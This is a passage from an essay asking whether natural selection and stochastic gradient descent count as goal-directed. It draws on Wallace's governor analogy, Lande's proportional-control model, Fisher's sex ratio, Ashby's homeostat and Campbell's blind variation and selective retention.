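To support this, Bedau describes two cases in which the marble moves just as before but its behaviour now has value. In one, a creature's organ of balance consists of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, and the creature stays upright if the marble-like object stays at the bottom. In the other, people put a marble in a bowl on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. In both cases the marble's behaviour has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. The marble has also become part of something more complex, but Bedau argues that this doesn't explain the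 difference, because a complicated solar system could contain a simple equilibrium system without either of them having a goal.

Bedau uses "good for" fairly strictly. A steady flow of water sustains the vortex over a bathtub drain, but the water isn't good for the vortex, because a vortex has no interests. A plant does have interests, even though it wants nothing. Bedau offers value only as a necessary condition, and he allows that it may be enough for a person to have intended the benefit.

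On this view SGD qualifies as goal-directed more easily than natural selection does, because engineers intend a low loss to be useful to them, just as they intend a governor to be. For selection to qualify, something with interests would have to benefit from it, and it is not obvious that a population or a lineage has interests. But value makes no difference to how a process behaves, so knowing who benefits won't help us predict what selection or SGD will do after a disturbance.

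### The cat at the mousehole

Persistence and plasticity have a second fault as marks of goal-directedness. They describe systems that succeed, but goal-directed behaviour often fails. The philosopher Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which no mouse comes. The cat never reaches an end state, so it can't be said to reach one by different routes. Its behaviour alone is also as consistent with waiting for a bird as with waiting for a mouse. Tugby calls this the problem of failure.

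The natural repair is to say that the cat's goal is a mouse if the cat would chase and catch a mouse if one appeared, changing course as necessary. Tugby thinks a repair like this is probably the best chance of defining goals without mentioning goals or intentions, but he shows that the obvious versions fail.

Suppose that whenever a mouse appeared, the cat's owner offered the cat some salmon, and the cat forgot about the mouse. The cat would not catch the mouse, although that was its goal until the salmon was offered. Tugby compares this with an older puzzle about electrical wires. One might say that a wire is live if current would flow on contact with a conductor. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device that cuts the power at the instant of contact, so that the wire is live but current would not flow.

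The philosopher David Lewis repaired the definition for wires by requiring that the thing keep its relevant internal properties while we test it. For the cat, this means keeping the same state of mind, which solves the salmon problem but not the problem of obstacles outside the cat. Tugby adapts a case about a bird of prey that always wounds its victims and never kills them. If this happens because unusual shadows disorient the bird, nothing inside the bird has changed, yet its behaviour would suggest that its goal is to wound. The opposite error is possible too. Scheffler noted that the cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, so the test wrongly implies that cream was already its goal when it crouched.

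If we add "provided that no obstacle is present", we have to say what an obstacle is. The list of possible obstacles is endless, and if we define an obstacle as anything that prevents the outcome, the definition means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it. Tugby does not claim that a satisfactory version is impossible, but he thinks these difficulties are good reason to consider the reverse view, in which goal-directedness is a real property of some systems and explains what they would do, much as fragility, on some accounts, explains why a glass would break.

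Some philosophers identify a system's goal by its inner representation of that goal, such as the position of a thermostat's dial. Tugby doubts that a thermostat literally represents anything. This hardly matters for the feedback test, since the dial only has to embody the reference state. That is one clear advantage of the feedback test, which can assign a goal even to a heater too weak to ever warm the room.

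The problem of failure is worst for a single episode, such as one cat on one afternoon. If we can run a process many times under different conditions, we can find out what it would do in each. We can then ask how often it reaches the end state, and in what range of conditions, instead of whether it always does.

### Goal-directedness by degrees

Counting successes in this way suggests a different response to the marble. Nagel and Braithwaite held that persistence and plasticity come in degrees, because one system can cope with a wider range of changes than another. Tugby wonders why we should not then say that the marble is goal-directed to a low degree and a homing missile to a high one. The marble returns to the bottom from anywhere in the bowl but not from the floor, whereas the missile follows a target over a large stretch of sky.

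This also weakens Nagel's complaint that the term would apply to nearly everything. Measuring a property can be useful even if everything has it, as with temperature. Lee and McShea (2020) took up the idea in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, proposing that biologists measure persistence and plasticity in observed behaviour to compare how goal-directed different systems are.

Any such measurement depends on the range of conditions. Suppose we define plasticity as the share of starting points from which a system reaches the end state. A bowl with a radius of 10 cm is sunk into a square table one metre wide, with its rim level with the surface. If we start the marble only inside the bowl, it always reaches the bottom, so its plasticity is 100%. If we start it at random points on the whole table, its plasticity is about 3%, because the bowl takes up 314 of the 10,000 square centimetres.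 Both figures are correct, but we can compare two systems only over ranges that we have chosen for some reason other than the result.

The AI safety researcher Alex Flint arrived at much the same pair of marks in *The Ground of Optimization* (2020), which defines an optimising system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. Moving toward the target from different points in the basin corresponds to plasticity, and continuing despite perturbations corresponds to persistence. Flint doesn't treat equilibrium as a problem, so a ball in a valley counts as an optimising system, with the valley as its basin and the lowest point as its target. A satellite doesn't count, because a push leaves it in a different orbit. By the same reasoning, a frictionless pendulum, which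 Bedau lists among the troublesome equilibrium systems, should not count either, because a push permanently changes its swing.

Flint then distinguishes among optimising systems by other features, including whether we can separate the part that optimises from the part it acts on, and whether a small change could give the system a new target. A torpedo rates highly on both, as does a thermostat, whose target we can change by turning a dial. The marble rates poorly, since we can move its resting place only by tilting or reshaping the bowl. So Flint still distinguishes the marble from the thermostat, but as different kinds of optimising system.

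### How to test for each mark

To test for persistence, an experimenter has to name the end state beforehand and choose a way to measure the distance from it. The experimenter then disturbs the process while it is under way, measures the distance at intervals afterwards, and compares the results with undisturbed runs. A control is also needed to show that the disturbance would have had a lasting effect if nothing had corrected it. For a thermostat, one opens the window with the heating disconnected and checks that the room stays cold. Without this control, a return to the old course might only mean that the disturbance was too weak. The experimenter should then vary the size and direction of the disturbance until the process no longer recovers, because these limits show how persistent the process is.

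A test for plasticity varies the starting points and the surroundings instead, and it has to include cases in which the process could have ended somewhere else. Ants in a box with one hole all leave by that hole wherever they start, so their shared exit doesn't show plasticity. The experimenter must also record the routes as well as the results. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* criticises the automatic recording in the Skinner box, a cage in which an animal presses a lever, because it counts the presses but doesn't record how the animal got to the lever or which paw it used. Those observations would show plasticity.

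## Whether differential reproduction is negative feedback

Of the four candidate goals for natural selection, a match between trait and environment is most like a thermostat's reference state. If a wolf population's legs are too short for catching the local prey, their average length increases over the generations, and if they are too long, it decreases. People have compared selection to a regulating device since the theory was first proposed.

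### Wallace's governor

The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace worked out natural selection independently of Darwin and in 1858 sent him an essay about it, *On the Tendency of Varieties to Depart Indefinitely From the Original Type*. Near the end, Wallace writes that the action of the principle is "exactly like that of the centrifugal governor of the steam engine", which corrects irregularities before anyone is likely to notice them.

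Wallace meant irregularities in the build of animals. He had noted that a weakness in one set of organs goes with strength in another, so that birds with weak feet have powerful wings, and animals without weapons are fast. He explained this by saying that varieties with an uncompensated weakness soon die out. So the deaths of unbalanced animals act as the governor that keeps organs in balance. Wallace did not suggest that a species steers its own evolution. Most of the essay is about change, and he saw no reason to set limits on how far varieties could move from the original type.

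Another passage is closer to the idea of a return after a disturbance. Wallace thought that racehorses and plough horses turned loose on the pampas would probably die out, but might instead lose their extreme qualities and revert to a common type within a few generations. This was a prediction, and he gave no records of such herds.

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson made much more of the comparison. Charles H. Smith, who has edited Wallace's writings, reports in *Wallace's Unfinished Business* (2004) that Bateson described an engine with a governor as a circle of causes in which, at some link, more of one thing means less of the next. Bateson credited Wallace with the first cybernetic model and concluded that selection acts mainly "to keep the species unvarying". Smith accepts this but points out that negative feedback alone cannot explain anything new. In *Alfred Russel Wallace, past and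 future* (2005), he therefore assigns the negative feedback to selection and looks for positive feedback in the way organisms move into new surroundings and form new relations there.

Smith (2021) acknowledges in *Wallace on the Balance of Nature* that Wallace did not know the concept of feedback. A few years before the essay, Wallace complained in a notebook that the phrase "balance of species" meant nothing. He wrote that one might admit a balance if one could imagine a state that proved a lack of balance, "but what state is that?" The same question applies to Bateson's claim, which is informative only if we can say how selection would behave if it were not negative feedback.

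The Soviet zoologist Ivan Schmalhausen went beyond analogy and, late in his career, combined evolutionary theory with cybernetics. *From the "Modern Synthesis" to cybernetics* (Levit, Hossfeld and Olsson, 2006) describes his model, which he set out in the 1950s and in a 1960 article, "Evolution and Cybernetics". In this model, the ecological community regulates the population. How well organisms feed, escape and breed conveys information to the community about the state of the population. The community in turn affects which organisms survive and breed, and so changes the hereditary material passed to the next generation.

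This makes selection a feedback loop, but such a loop can either correct a departure or amplify it, depending on the case.

### A variant that is simply better

Suppose that long-legged wolves leave 1.01 surviving pups for every 1.00 that short-legged wolves leave, and that 1% of the population has long legs. By the rule in the first section, the ratio of long-legged to short-legged wolves grows by 1% in each generation. To get from 1:99 to 1:1, it needs

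$$\frac{\ln 99}{\ln 1.01} \approx 460 \text{ generations.}$$

If the goal is a population in which every wolf has long legs, the error is the share of wolves that still have short ones. The rule for the wolves gives the change per generation as

$$p' - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(w_1 - w_2)}{\bar{w}}.$$

The long-legged share gains about 0.01 percentage points in a generation when it is 1%, and about 0.25 when it is 50%. The error has roughly halved, but the correction is 25 times as large, as if a thermostat heated a lukewarm room much harder than a freezing one.

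Long-legged wolves produce more long-legged wolves, so the more there are, the more they add. This is positive feedback, as in an amplifier. Selection therefore does not always act to keep a species as it is, and not all of the positive feedback in Smith's account has to come from the movement of organisms.

After the halfway point, the gain shrinks again, and reaching 99% takes another 460 generations. Near the end, each generation removes about 1% of the remaining short-legged share. The gain depends on the product $p(1-p)$, which measures how mixed the population is, not on the distance left to go, although this last stretch, seen alone, could easily be mistaken for a thermostat approaching its setting. If there are no long-legged wolves, the error is at its maximum and the correction is zero.

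We measure a thermostat's response by the change in the room's temperature, and the counterpart here is the change in the population's make-up. The growth rate of the long-legged type does fall as the error falls, from about 1% per generation at the start to about 0.5% at the halfway point, but it is not the response to compare with the thermostat's.

### A trait with a best value

Leg length usually has a best value, since very long legs break easily. In 1976 the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande published a model of selection on such a trait. Here $\theta$ is the best length, or optimum, and $\bar{z}$ is the population's average. Leg lengths follow a bell-shaped curve with variance $\sigma^2$, and fitness follows another bell-shaped curve, centered on the optimum, with width $\omega$.

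Multiplying the two curves gives the leg lengths of the next generation's parents, weighted by how many pups they leave. The parents' average is closer to the optimum than the old average was, by a fraction $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\omega^2)$ of the distance. The pups inherit only part of this shift, because some differences in leg length come from diet and accidents. That part is the heritability, $h^2$. So

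$$\bar{z}_{\text{new}} = \bar{z} + k\,(\theta - \bar{z}), \qquad k = \frac{h^2\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\omega^2}.$$

This is the same rule as the thermostat's, with the optimum in place of 20 °C. Engineers call it proportional control because the correction is a fixed fraction of the error.

Suppose the optimum is 80 cm, the average is 78 cm, $\sigma$ is 1 cm, $\omega$ is 3 cm and the heritability is one half. Then $k = 0.5 \times 1/10 = 0.05$. The parents average 78.2 cm and their pups 78.1 cm. The gap is now 1.9 cm, so the average rises by 0.095 cm in the next generation. The gap halves in about 14 generations. If the average had started at 82 cm, it would have fallen at the same rate.

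Selection can't overshoot in this model, as a badly tuned thermostat can, because both the heritability and the fraction $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\omega^2)$ are at most 1.

If the optimum itself rises by 0.01 cm per generation, perhaps because the prey are slowly getting faster, the average falls behind until the correction, 5% of the gap, equals 0.01 cm. It then follows the optimum at a distance of $0.01/0.05 = 0.2$ cm. The room with the open window stayed 2 degrees below its setting for the same reason. In a 1908 article that Smith quotes, Wallace claimed that the causes that keep a species adjusted to its environment also adjust it automatically to a new one, because environments always change very gradually. His claim holds in the model as long as the change is gradual. If the optimum moved by 0.5 cm per generation, the gap would grow toward 10 cm, where average fitness would be less than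 1% of its value at the optimum. The population would die out long before the gap grew that large.

The model also assumes that heritable variation stays constant, although selection tends to use it up and mutation has to replace it. If heritability falls to zero, $k$ is zero, and the population does not change, however poorly its legs suit the prey.

The proportionality comes from the assumed shape of the fitness curve. If fitness instead fell by the same percentage for every centimetre away from the optimum, selection would still oppose the error, but the population would approach the optimum at a constant speed until it was close. So the environment determines whether selection behaves like a proportional controller, and biologists have to measure the curve's shape for each trait.

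Even an exact fit to the thermostat's rule would not establish feedback, because the marble in a bowl of syrup follows the same rule. But selection meets several conditions on the feedback checklist that the marble does not clearly meet. The wolves use their own energy to breed, and the pattern of births and deaths depends on the population's present average and changes with it.

### The sex ratio

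Many animals produce about equal numbers of sons and daughters, although far fewer males would often be enough to father all the young. Ronald Fisher gave the standard explanation in 1930. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have exactly as many offspring in total as the females.

Suppose a population has 40 males and 60 females, and they have 120 offspring. The males average 3 each and the females 2. A typical brood of four sons and six daughters therefore yields 24 grandchildren, while a brood of six sons and four daughters yields 26. A heritable tendency to have more sons will then spread, and the share of males will rise. With 60 males and 40 females, a heritable tendency to have more daughters would spread instead.

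The advantage of the rarer sex shrinks as the sex ratio approaches equality. With 40% males, a son has on average 1 more offspring than a daughter. With 45% males, he has about 0.48 more, and with 50% he has no advantage. Strictly, the parents' total investment in each sex settles at equality, not the number of sons and daughters. If a son takes twice as many resources to raise as a daughter, the balance is at one son for every two daughters, because each son then has on average twice as many offspring as a daughter.

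The two gene variants in the first section that persisted together behave similarly. Their fitnesses of 0.9, 1 and 0.8 made the share of $A$ settle at two-thirds, and the change per generation works out as

$$p' - p = \frac{0.3\,p\,q\left(\tfrac{2}{3} - p\right)}{\bar{w}}.$$

The bracket is the error. From 50%, the share rises to about 51.4% in one generation, and from 80% it falls to about 79.3%.

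The sex ratio is a better case of negative feedback than leg length. A surplus of females itself makes it an advantage to have sons, so the population produces its own correcting signal. The reference state also depends on how the organisms reproduce, and one can work it out beforehand from the fact that everyone has two parents and from the resources needed to produce each sex. A population with more females could often grow faster, but the feedback test doesn't require the goal to be beneficial.

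### What holds the optimum

The checklist requires something in the system to embody the reference state, which is a difficulty for leg length. Neither the wolves nor their prey carry a record of 80 cm. The figure follows from factors such as how fast the prey run, how rough the ground is and how easily long bones break. On this view, "optimum" is only a biologist's name for the place where selection on leg length would stop, just as we might call the ditch the boulder's goal. Powers, who placed the reference signal inside the organism, would presumably agree.

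The opposing view compares a population to a torpedo, which holds no record of its target ship's position and only responds to signals that depend on it. On this view, a population responds to the optimal leg length in the same way, because the number of pups that wolves of each leg length leave depends on where the optimum is. If the optimum moves, the population starts evolving toward the new one.

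The analogy is good but incomplete. A torpedo can steer towards a ship by comparing the noise at two microphones, one on each side. The ship is outside, but the torpedo contains a standard, that the two noises should be equal, and a circuit that registers any difference. Selection has no such standard. It depends only on differences between wolves, such as wolves with 79 cm legs leaving more pups than wolves with 77 cm legs. If every wolf had inherited legs of exactly 77 cm, they would be just as badly matched to their environment, but selection would have no differences to act on. By contrast, the torpedo's circuit would still register an error if a jammed rudder kept it from steering.

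One can avoid the difficulty by counting the habitat as part of the system. Then the terrain and the prey embody the optimum, and changing them is equivalent to turning the dial. One could test this by putting the wolves among slower prey and seeing whether their legs get shorter over the generations. But a bowl embodies the marble's resting place in the same way, so the marble would meet this condition too, and only the other conditions would exclude it. So selection toward an optimum passes the feedback test if the system includes the habitat, but fails the reference-state condition if the system is the population alone.

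Artificial selection is a clearer case of negative feedback. Suppose a breeder measures the animals in each generation, compares their average with a written target, and selects more strictly the further the average is from the target. The target is a reference state, and the breeder responds to the error. *Optimal evolutionary control for artificial selection on molecular phenotypes* (2019) considers how experimenters could use methods from control theory to steer evolving molecules toward a desired function. It notes that mutation, chance differences in reproduction and changes in the environment make the outcome hard to predict, which is a good reason to keep adjusting the selection.

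### Populations that move their own target

The example so far assumes that the wolves do not affect the optimum leg length, but many organisms change the conditions that select them. Biologists call this niche construction. Darwin wrote books on two examples, coral reefs and the soil that earthworms produce. Krakauer cites both in *The Evolution of Selection* when introducing a 1996 paper by John Odling-Smee, a founder of the study of niche construction. Krakauer begins with the governor passage and attributes it to Darwin and Wallace jointly, but it is in Wallace's essay, and the biologist John Reiss finds no real parallel to it in Darwin's thinking.

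Suppose that faster wolves cause the deer to evolve greater speed, so that each centimetre the wolves gain raises the optimum by $b$ centimetres. The gap then shrinks by the fraction $k(1-b)$ per generation instead of $k$. With $k = 0.05$ and $b = 0.5$, the gap takes about 27 generations to halve instead of 14, and wolves that start at 78 cm with an optimum of 80 cm end up at 82 cm. If $b$ is 1, the gap stays the same while wolves and deer both keep getting faster. If $b$ is 1.2, the gap grows by 1% per generation, although selection moves the wolves toward the current optimum at every step. If $b$ is negative, the wolves' change brings the optimum toward them, and the gap closes sooner.

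The feedback in this extended loop is negative only if $b$ is less than 1. A population that does not affect its environment has $b = 0$, so in this model it always approaches the optimum. For a population that does affect its environment, biologists have to measure the effect before they can say whether selection corrects the mismatch. A nonzero $b$ also creates a problem for the reference state, because one can no longer specify the end state from the environment alone.

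### Proteins with "cruise control"

Raj Chakrabarti, Herschel Rabitz, Stacey Springs and George McLendon claimed in *Mutagenic evidence for the optimal control of evolutionary dynamics* (*Physical Review Letters*, 2008) to have evidence that evolution regulates itself. The longer preprint by Chakrabarti, Rabitz and McLendon, *Optimal control of evolutionary dynamics* (2008), opens with Wallace's governor and presents the data as the first direct, quantitative evidence for his idea.

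The data concern proteins that pass electrons along a chain inside cells. The chain drives pumps that help cells make ATP, their main fuel. Each protein has a redox potential, measured in millivolts (mV), which reflects how strongly it attracts electrons. In earlier experiments on one of these proteins, cytochrome $b_{562}$, members of the team had replaced amino acids at four positions near the active site. The variants' potentials spanned about 160 mV, with the natural protein at one end. If selection had only made the protein robust to mutations, one would expect its potential to be near the middle.

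Chakrabarti and colleagues found a similar bias in published data on five other groups of proteins, but its size varies a lot. They fitted a bell-shaped curve to the mutants in each group and calculated the chance that a mutation would push the potential past the supposed extreme. If there were no bias, the chance would be 50%. It is about 5% for cytochrome $b_{562}$ and the Rieske proteins, 8% for cytochrome $c$, and between 28% and 34% for the other three groups, which are therefore biased but hardly at an extreme.

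They then argued that selection could not have favoured extreme potentials directly, because ATP production has no simple relation to them. In a related family of four proteins, two have potentials near the low end and two near the high end, so direct selection would have had to keep reversing. Instead they treated the potentials as controls, like the throttle and brake of a train. Optimal control theory, the mathematics of how to vary a control over time to get the best result, implies that the fastest journey between two stations is often full power followed by full braking. Engineers call this "bang-bang" control. In the model for the proteins, the rate of change of each pump's contribution is

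$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = f_i + g_i\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the contribution, $\varepsilon_i$ is the potential, and $f_i$ and $g_i$ depend on the state of the chain. Because the potential enters only as a multiple and has an upper and a lower limit, the best value is always one of the limits. The potential jumps to the other limit when its effect on fitness changes sign.

This does not obviously rule out ordinary selection. If a higher potential used to raise fitness and now lowers it, selection has reversed, even if the cause is the rest of the chain rather than the outside world. The preprint also assumes that the pumps' efficiency depends on the potentials, so selection for more ATP can act on the potentials. The prediction of extremes depends on having no penalty for the size of the potential. When Chakrabarti and colleagues add such a penalty, intermediate values can be optimal.

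The larger problem here is that bang-bang control is not error correction. A trait may be at the edge of its range because selection favoured as much of it as possible, with no reference state and no error to correct. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that their finding implies nothing about the mechanism that produces the optimum.

Princeton University's press release about the work, *Evolution's new wrinkle* (2008), was much less cautious. It said that the proteins "acted to correct any imbalance" that artificial mutations had imposed on them, and compared them to cruise control in a car. The evolutionary biologist Jonathan Eisen quoted the release in his blog post *This press release deserves some sort of award* and wrote that it sounded like "complete nonsense", though he was not sure and asked whether anybody knew more. A reader who had tracked down the paper suspected "unsupported extrapolation",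 but admitted to not knowing optimal control theory.

The sceptics were right on the main point. The experiments in the preprint measure the potentials of altered proteins, and none tracks a chain as it recovers. To find feedback, one would have to alter a protein, let organisms carrying it breed for many generations, and see whether the potential returned to its old value and did so faster after a larger change.

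## Ashby's ultrastability and Campbell's blind variation and selective retention

A thermostat's corrections oppose the error, but mutations aren't directed this way. If natural selection is a control system, it must therefore work with undirected changes. According to Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a control system of this kind in 1947.

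The problem of learning led Ashby to the machine. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may walk almost into the fire, spit at it or try to sniff it, but later it sits where the fire warms it neither too much nor too little. Ashby wanted to know what kind of machine could improve its own behaviour as the kitten does, although no part of the machine has information about what the whole should do.

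### The homeostat

Ashby's homeostat has four units, each with a magnet that swings on a pivot. Each unit sends out a current proportional to its magnet's distance from the centre, and this current pushes the other three magnets. When one magnet moves, the others move too, and their currents push the first in turn. With good settings, this fast loop is ordinary negative feedback, and the magnets settle at the centre and return there after a push. With bad settings, the pushes reinforce one another and drive the magnets away from the centre, as a thermostat wired backwards drives a room away from its set temperature.

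The settings determine how much of each current gets through and in which direction it pushes. In each unit, a 25-position switch controls some of these settings, and Ashby took their values from a published table of random numbers. The four switches allow $25^4 = 390{,}625$ combinations. If a magnet swings about 45° from the centre, a relay closes and the unit's switch moves one position at a time until the magnet is back within the limit. This second, slower loop has no mechanism for working out which setting would be better.

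Ashby called such a system ultrastable. In an animal, the essential variables correspond to the magnets' positions. These are quantities, such as body temperature, that must stay within limits for the animal to live. Ashby noted that the resetting has to start before a variable reaches its lethal limit. Di Paolo (2006), in lecture slides, calls the arrangement "double feedback". One loop runs through the animal's senses and movements, and the other runs from the essential variables to the parameters that govern its behaviour.

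In the simplest run Ashby published, one unit acted on its own magnet. He pushed the magnet aside and it came straight back. He then reversed the connection between the unit's output and its input, so the magnet moved away from the centre and crossed the limit. The switch moved on one position, and the new setting happened to compensate for the reversal. The magnet returned, and came back again after another push. When Ashby reversed the connection a second time, the next three settings failed. The fourth brought the magnet back, and the switch stopped.

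The machine could also cope with changes that Ashby had not thought of when he built it. In one test he joined two magnets with a glass fibre, so that they had to move together. This made the machine unstable, but it found settings that were stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again. Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round. An ordinary automatic pilot would keep tilting the plane further, whereas an ultrastable one would try other connections once the tilt passed a limit.

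The goal of an ultrastable system can also be adjusted, much as if by a dial. Ashby imagines a system that must keep its variables between 0 and 10 and that receives the signal $5a - 20$ from an outside quantity $a$. The system will end up with settings that hold $a$ between 4 and 6. If the signal changes to $5a + 5$, the system will search for new settings and hold $a$ between −1 and 1.

The second loop therefore has a reference state embodied in the system, and the error triggers the response. But a single reset does not oppose the error and may well make it worse. Only a series of resets tends to bring the magnet back. The homeostat's recovery from unforeseen disturbances suggests that we should count it as goal-directed. If we do, a process can be goal-directed even though its individual changes are undirected.

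### What Ashby said about natural selection

Ashby wrote in his preface that the book develops, in a sense, a theory of the "natural selection" of patterns of behaviour. The truism that the dead cannot breed implies that successful organisms tend to replace unsuccessful ones. In the nervous system, he thought, the truism that unstable things tend to destroy themselves similarly implies that stable things tend to replace them. In his journal, which the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive has put online, he describes both evolution and the homeostat as "information-amplifiers". Their parts correspond roughly as follows.

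| Part | Homeostat | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|
| Essential variables | Positions of the magnets | Body temperature, water in the blood and so on |
| Limits | About 45° from the centre | Values beyond which the organism dies |
| Settings | Positions of the switches | Genes |
| Random reset | The next position on the switch | Mutation and the reshuffling of genes |
| Stopping | No resets while the magnets stay within limits | No counterpart |

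In 1945 Ashby described a species' adaptation as a return to equilibrium, like the homeostat's, and as only apparently purposeful (British Library, 2016). One of his aphorisms, published by the Cybernetics Society, reads: "The species is fundamentally aimless (it finds its goals as it goes along)." On an index card about natural selection, he wrote that the study of evolution should not try to explain adaptation but simply deduce "what will happen?"

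These remarks don't settle whether selection is goal-directed, because Ashby thought the homeostat's purpose was only apparent too, and the homeostat does well on the tests of feedback and persistence. His denial of purpose means that neither process needs foresight. Whether selection passes the same tests depends on how closely it resembles the homeostat.

### Where the comparison fails

The homeostat tries new settings only when something has gone wrong, whereas mutations occur in thriving populations as well as failing ones. Some bacteria make more copying errors under stress, but these errors are not directed at whatever causes the stress.

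The homeostat also stops searching as soon as it is safe. Ashby made this part of his definition of trial and error, which ends at the first trial that relieves the irritation. Suppose we make the earlier thermostat ultrastable by having it draw a new value of $k$, its multiple of the error, whenever the room is below 10 °C or above 30 °C. The room is at 18 °C when someone reverses the wires, which changes $k$ to −0.5. The temperature falls to 17, 15.5, 13.25 and 9.9 °C, and the device draws a new value. If it draws −0.2, the room cools to 7.9 °C and the device draws again. If it now draws 1.7, the temperature goes to 28.5 °C, then 14.0, 24.2 and 17.1. These swings are unpleasant, but they stay within the limits and slowly die away, so the device keeps 1.7. A value of 1 would have brought the room to 20 °C in a single step, but the device draws a new value only when the temperature is outside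 the limits.

Selection continues even if the short-legged wolves are in no danger, and long-legged wolves with a 1% advantage still take over. Ashby wrote on another card that, by his theory, all improvement comes from eliminating the bad, but in a population the worse of two good types also disappears. Selection is therefore more like a search for the best available variant than for an acceptable one, and a match between trait and environment is a better candidate for its goal than safety.

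The homeostat is also a single machine that survives its failures, whereas a population's failures are deaths or missing offspring. If too many members fail at once, none are left to try the next variant. But a population can test many variants at the same time and keep partial successes. Suppose ten two-way switches must all be in the right position. A machine that resets all ten at random whenever any is wrong needs 1,024 trials on average. A machine that can work on one switch at a time and keep each one that is right needs about 20. The homeostat's units can only detect whether their magnets are within limits, so it cannot in general save a setting that would be useful in a better combination. Selection often can, because a gene that helps a little can spread before the other useful genes appear. Ashby noted on one of his cards how much time selection in stages can save.

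### Survival of the lineage as a goal

The homeostat keeps its essential variables within limits, and selection might similarly keep a lineage in existence. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby asked what survives over the ages and answered that certain gene-patterns do, not individual organisms. The gene-patterns most likely to last are those that put some defence between themselves and a dangerous world, such as a tortoise's shell or a human brain. Inquiry Into Inquiry's blog post *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 3* (2019) reproduces this passage. In a later passage, which Inquiry Into Inquiry also reproduces, Ashby concluded that selection favours gene-patterns that produce a good regulator between disturbances and the essential variables.

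This explains why organisms are good at staying alive, but it does not show that selection steers lineages away from extinction. A homeostat responds when a magnet goes beyond its limit, whereas a lineage close to extinction usually produces fewer new variants. If one birth in 10,000 brings a useful mutation, a population with 1,000 births per generation gets one about every ten generations. If births fall to 100, it gets one about every hundred generations.

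Selection can even cause extinction. The biologist W. D. Hamilton described one way in 1967. Suppose a gene on the Y chromosome, which fathers pass only to sons, makes all of a male's offspring male. An ordinary male has as many daughters as sons, so a male with this gene has twice as many sons, and the ratio of carriers to other males doubles in every generation. If one male in 1,000 has the gene at first, about half do after ten generations and more than 99% after seventeen. Selection favours the gene in every generation, but eventually hardly any females are born, and the lineage dies out unless a gene that counteracts the effect arises in time.

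A goal also has to be a state that the process could miss. If the goal is the survival of whatever survives, selection cannot miss it, because the claim is only that what persists, persists. A stone that lasts on a beach while softer ones wear away would reach the same goal. Ashby was happy to count such cases as selection, since his cards list waves on the coast and the grading of emery as examples.

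The survival of a particular lineage, named in advance, is not a truism, since a given population of wolves may or may not have descendants in 10,000 years. It is a proper end state, but there is little good evidence that selection tends toward it. By common estimates, more than 99% of the species that have ever lived are extinct, and selection acted on all of them. Biologists who look only at living lineages will see an unbroken record of survival because the extinct ones are missing from the sample. Survival of the lineage therefore looks like the weakest of the four candidate goals.

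### Campbell's scheme

The psychologist Donald Campbell generalised the comparison between trial and error and selection. His 1960 article, *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes*, argued that every real gain in knowledge requires a way of producing variation, a consistent process of selection, and a way of preserving or multiplying the selected variants. His 1974 chapter "Evolutionary Epistemology", in a volume on the philosopher Karl Popper, extended the scheme from animals groping their way around to vision, language and science. The talk *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation* (2015) traces the idea to the philosopher Alexander Bain, who published *The Senses and the Intellect* in 1855, four years before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

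The second condition is that selection be consistent. If prey favoured long legs in one generation and short legs in the next, a wolf population would have variation and inheritance but would accumulate no adaptations.

A variation is blind if its chance of occurring does not depend on whether it would succeed. Blind variations can still have causes, and some can be more likely than others. Someone who tries the keys on a ring from left to right follows a regular order, but the order is blind because a key's place on the ring has nothing to do with whether it fits the lock. The homeostat's switches are also blind without being random when they run, since they step through their fixed positions in order. Ashby's definition of trial and error requires that a new trial be no better than the last, "but only different".

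Blindness also comes in degrees. If the person with the keys remembers that the right one is brass and tries the brass ones first, the search is partly sighted. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, describes each idea by its initial probability, its final usefulness, and how much the thinker knew about its usefulness beforehand. He thinks the dispute over Campbell's theory may have lasted so long because neither side had properly defined "creativity" or "blindness".

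Much of what animals and people do is not blind. Campbell accounted for this with vicarious selectors, which are inner tests that stand in for outer ones. An animal that tastes something bitter can spit it out before the poison kills it, and a person who sees a cliff can avoid it without first falling. Ashby's limits work in the same way, because the relay in the homeostat acts before any damage occurs. Campbell thought that these inner selectors were themselves products of earlier blind variation and selection, so an animal's apparent foresight comes from selection through its ancestors' failures. The selectors can also be wrong, as when an artificial sweetener tastes nourishing.

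Campbell tried to explain purposive achievements, such as an animal's search for food, by selection, which he saw as a process without purpose. His scheme also suggests why someone might deny that evolution is purposive. An animal looking for sweet things has an inner standard for judging each thing it finds, whereas in the natural selection of wolves, births and deaths do the selecting directly, with no inner test that stands in for survival and reproduction. But Campbell's scheme does not by itself rule out that selection is goal-directed in the behavioural sense, because blind variation with a consistent test can reach the same end state from many starting points, as the homeostat does.

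### From blind trials to the gradient

SGD is not blind in Campbell's sense, because the gradient makes changes that lower the loss on the current sample much more likely than chance would. Its foresight is limited, since the gradient gives only the slope at the current weights and too large a step can raise the loss.

Evolution strategies are a middle case. They make many copies of a network, add small random numbers to each copy's weights, and measure each copy's loss. The trials are blind, but the resulting step is not, because it moves the original weights toward the copies that did well and away from those that did badly. In the toy network with one weight, the average loss over the two examples is $(w-3)^2 + 1$, which is 10 at $w = 0$. A copy with weight 0.1 has a loss of 9.41, and a copy with weight −0.1 has a loss of 10.61. The difference between these losses, divided by the distance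 of 0.2, is −6, which is exactly the gradient of the average loss, found without computing a derivative. The wolves' average leg length changed similarly, with each length weighted by the number of pups left by the wolves that had it.

Researchers long doubted that such methods could work on very large networks. In 2025, Xin Qiu and colleagues reported in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that they had used one to adjust all the weights of language models with billions of weights, and that it outperformed standard reinforcement learning in several respects.

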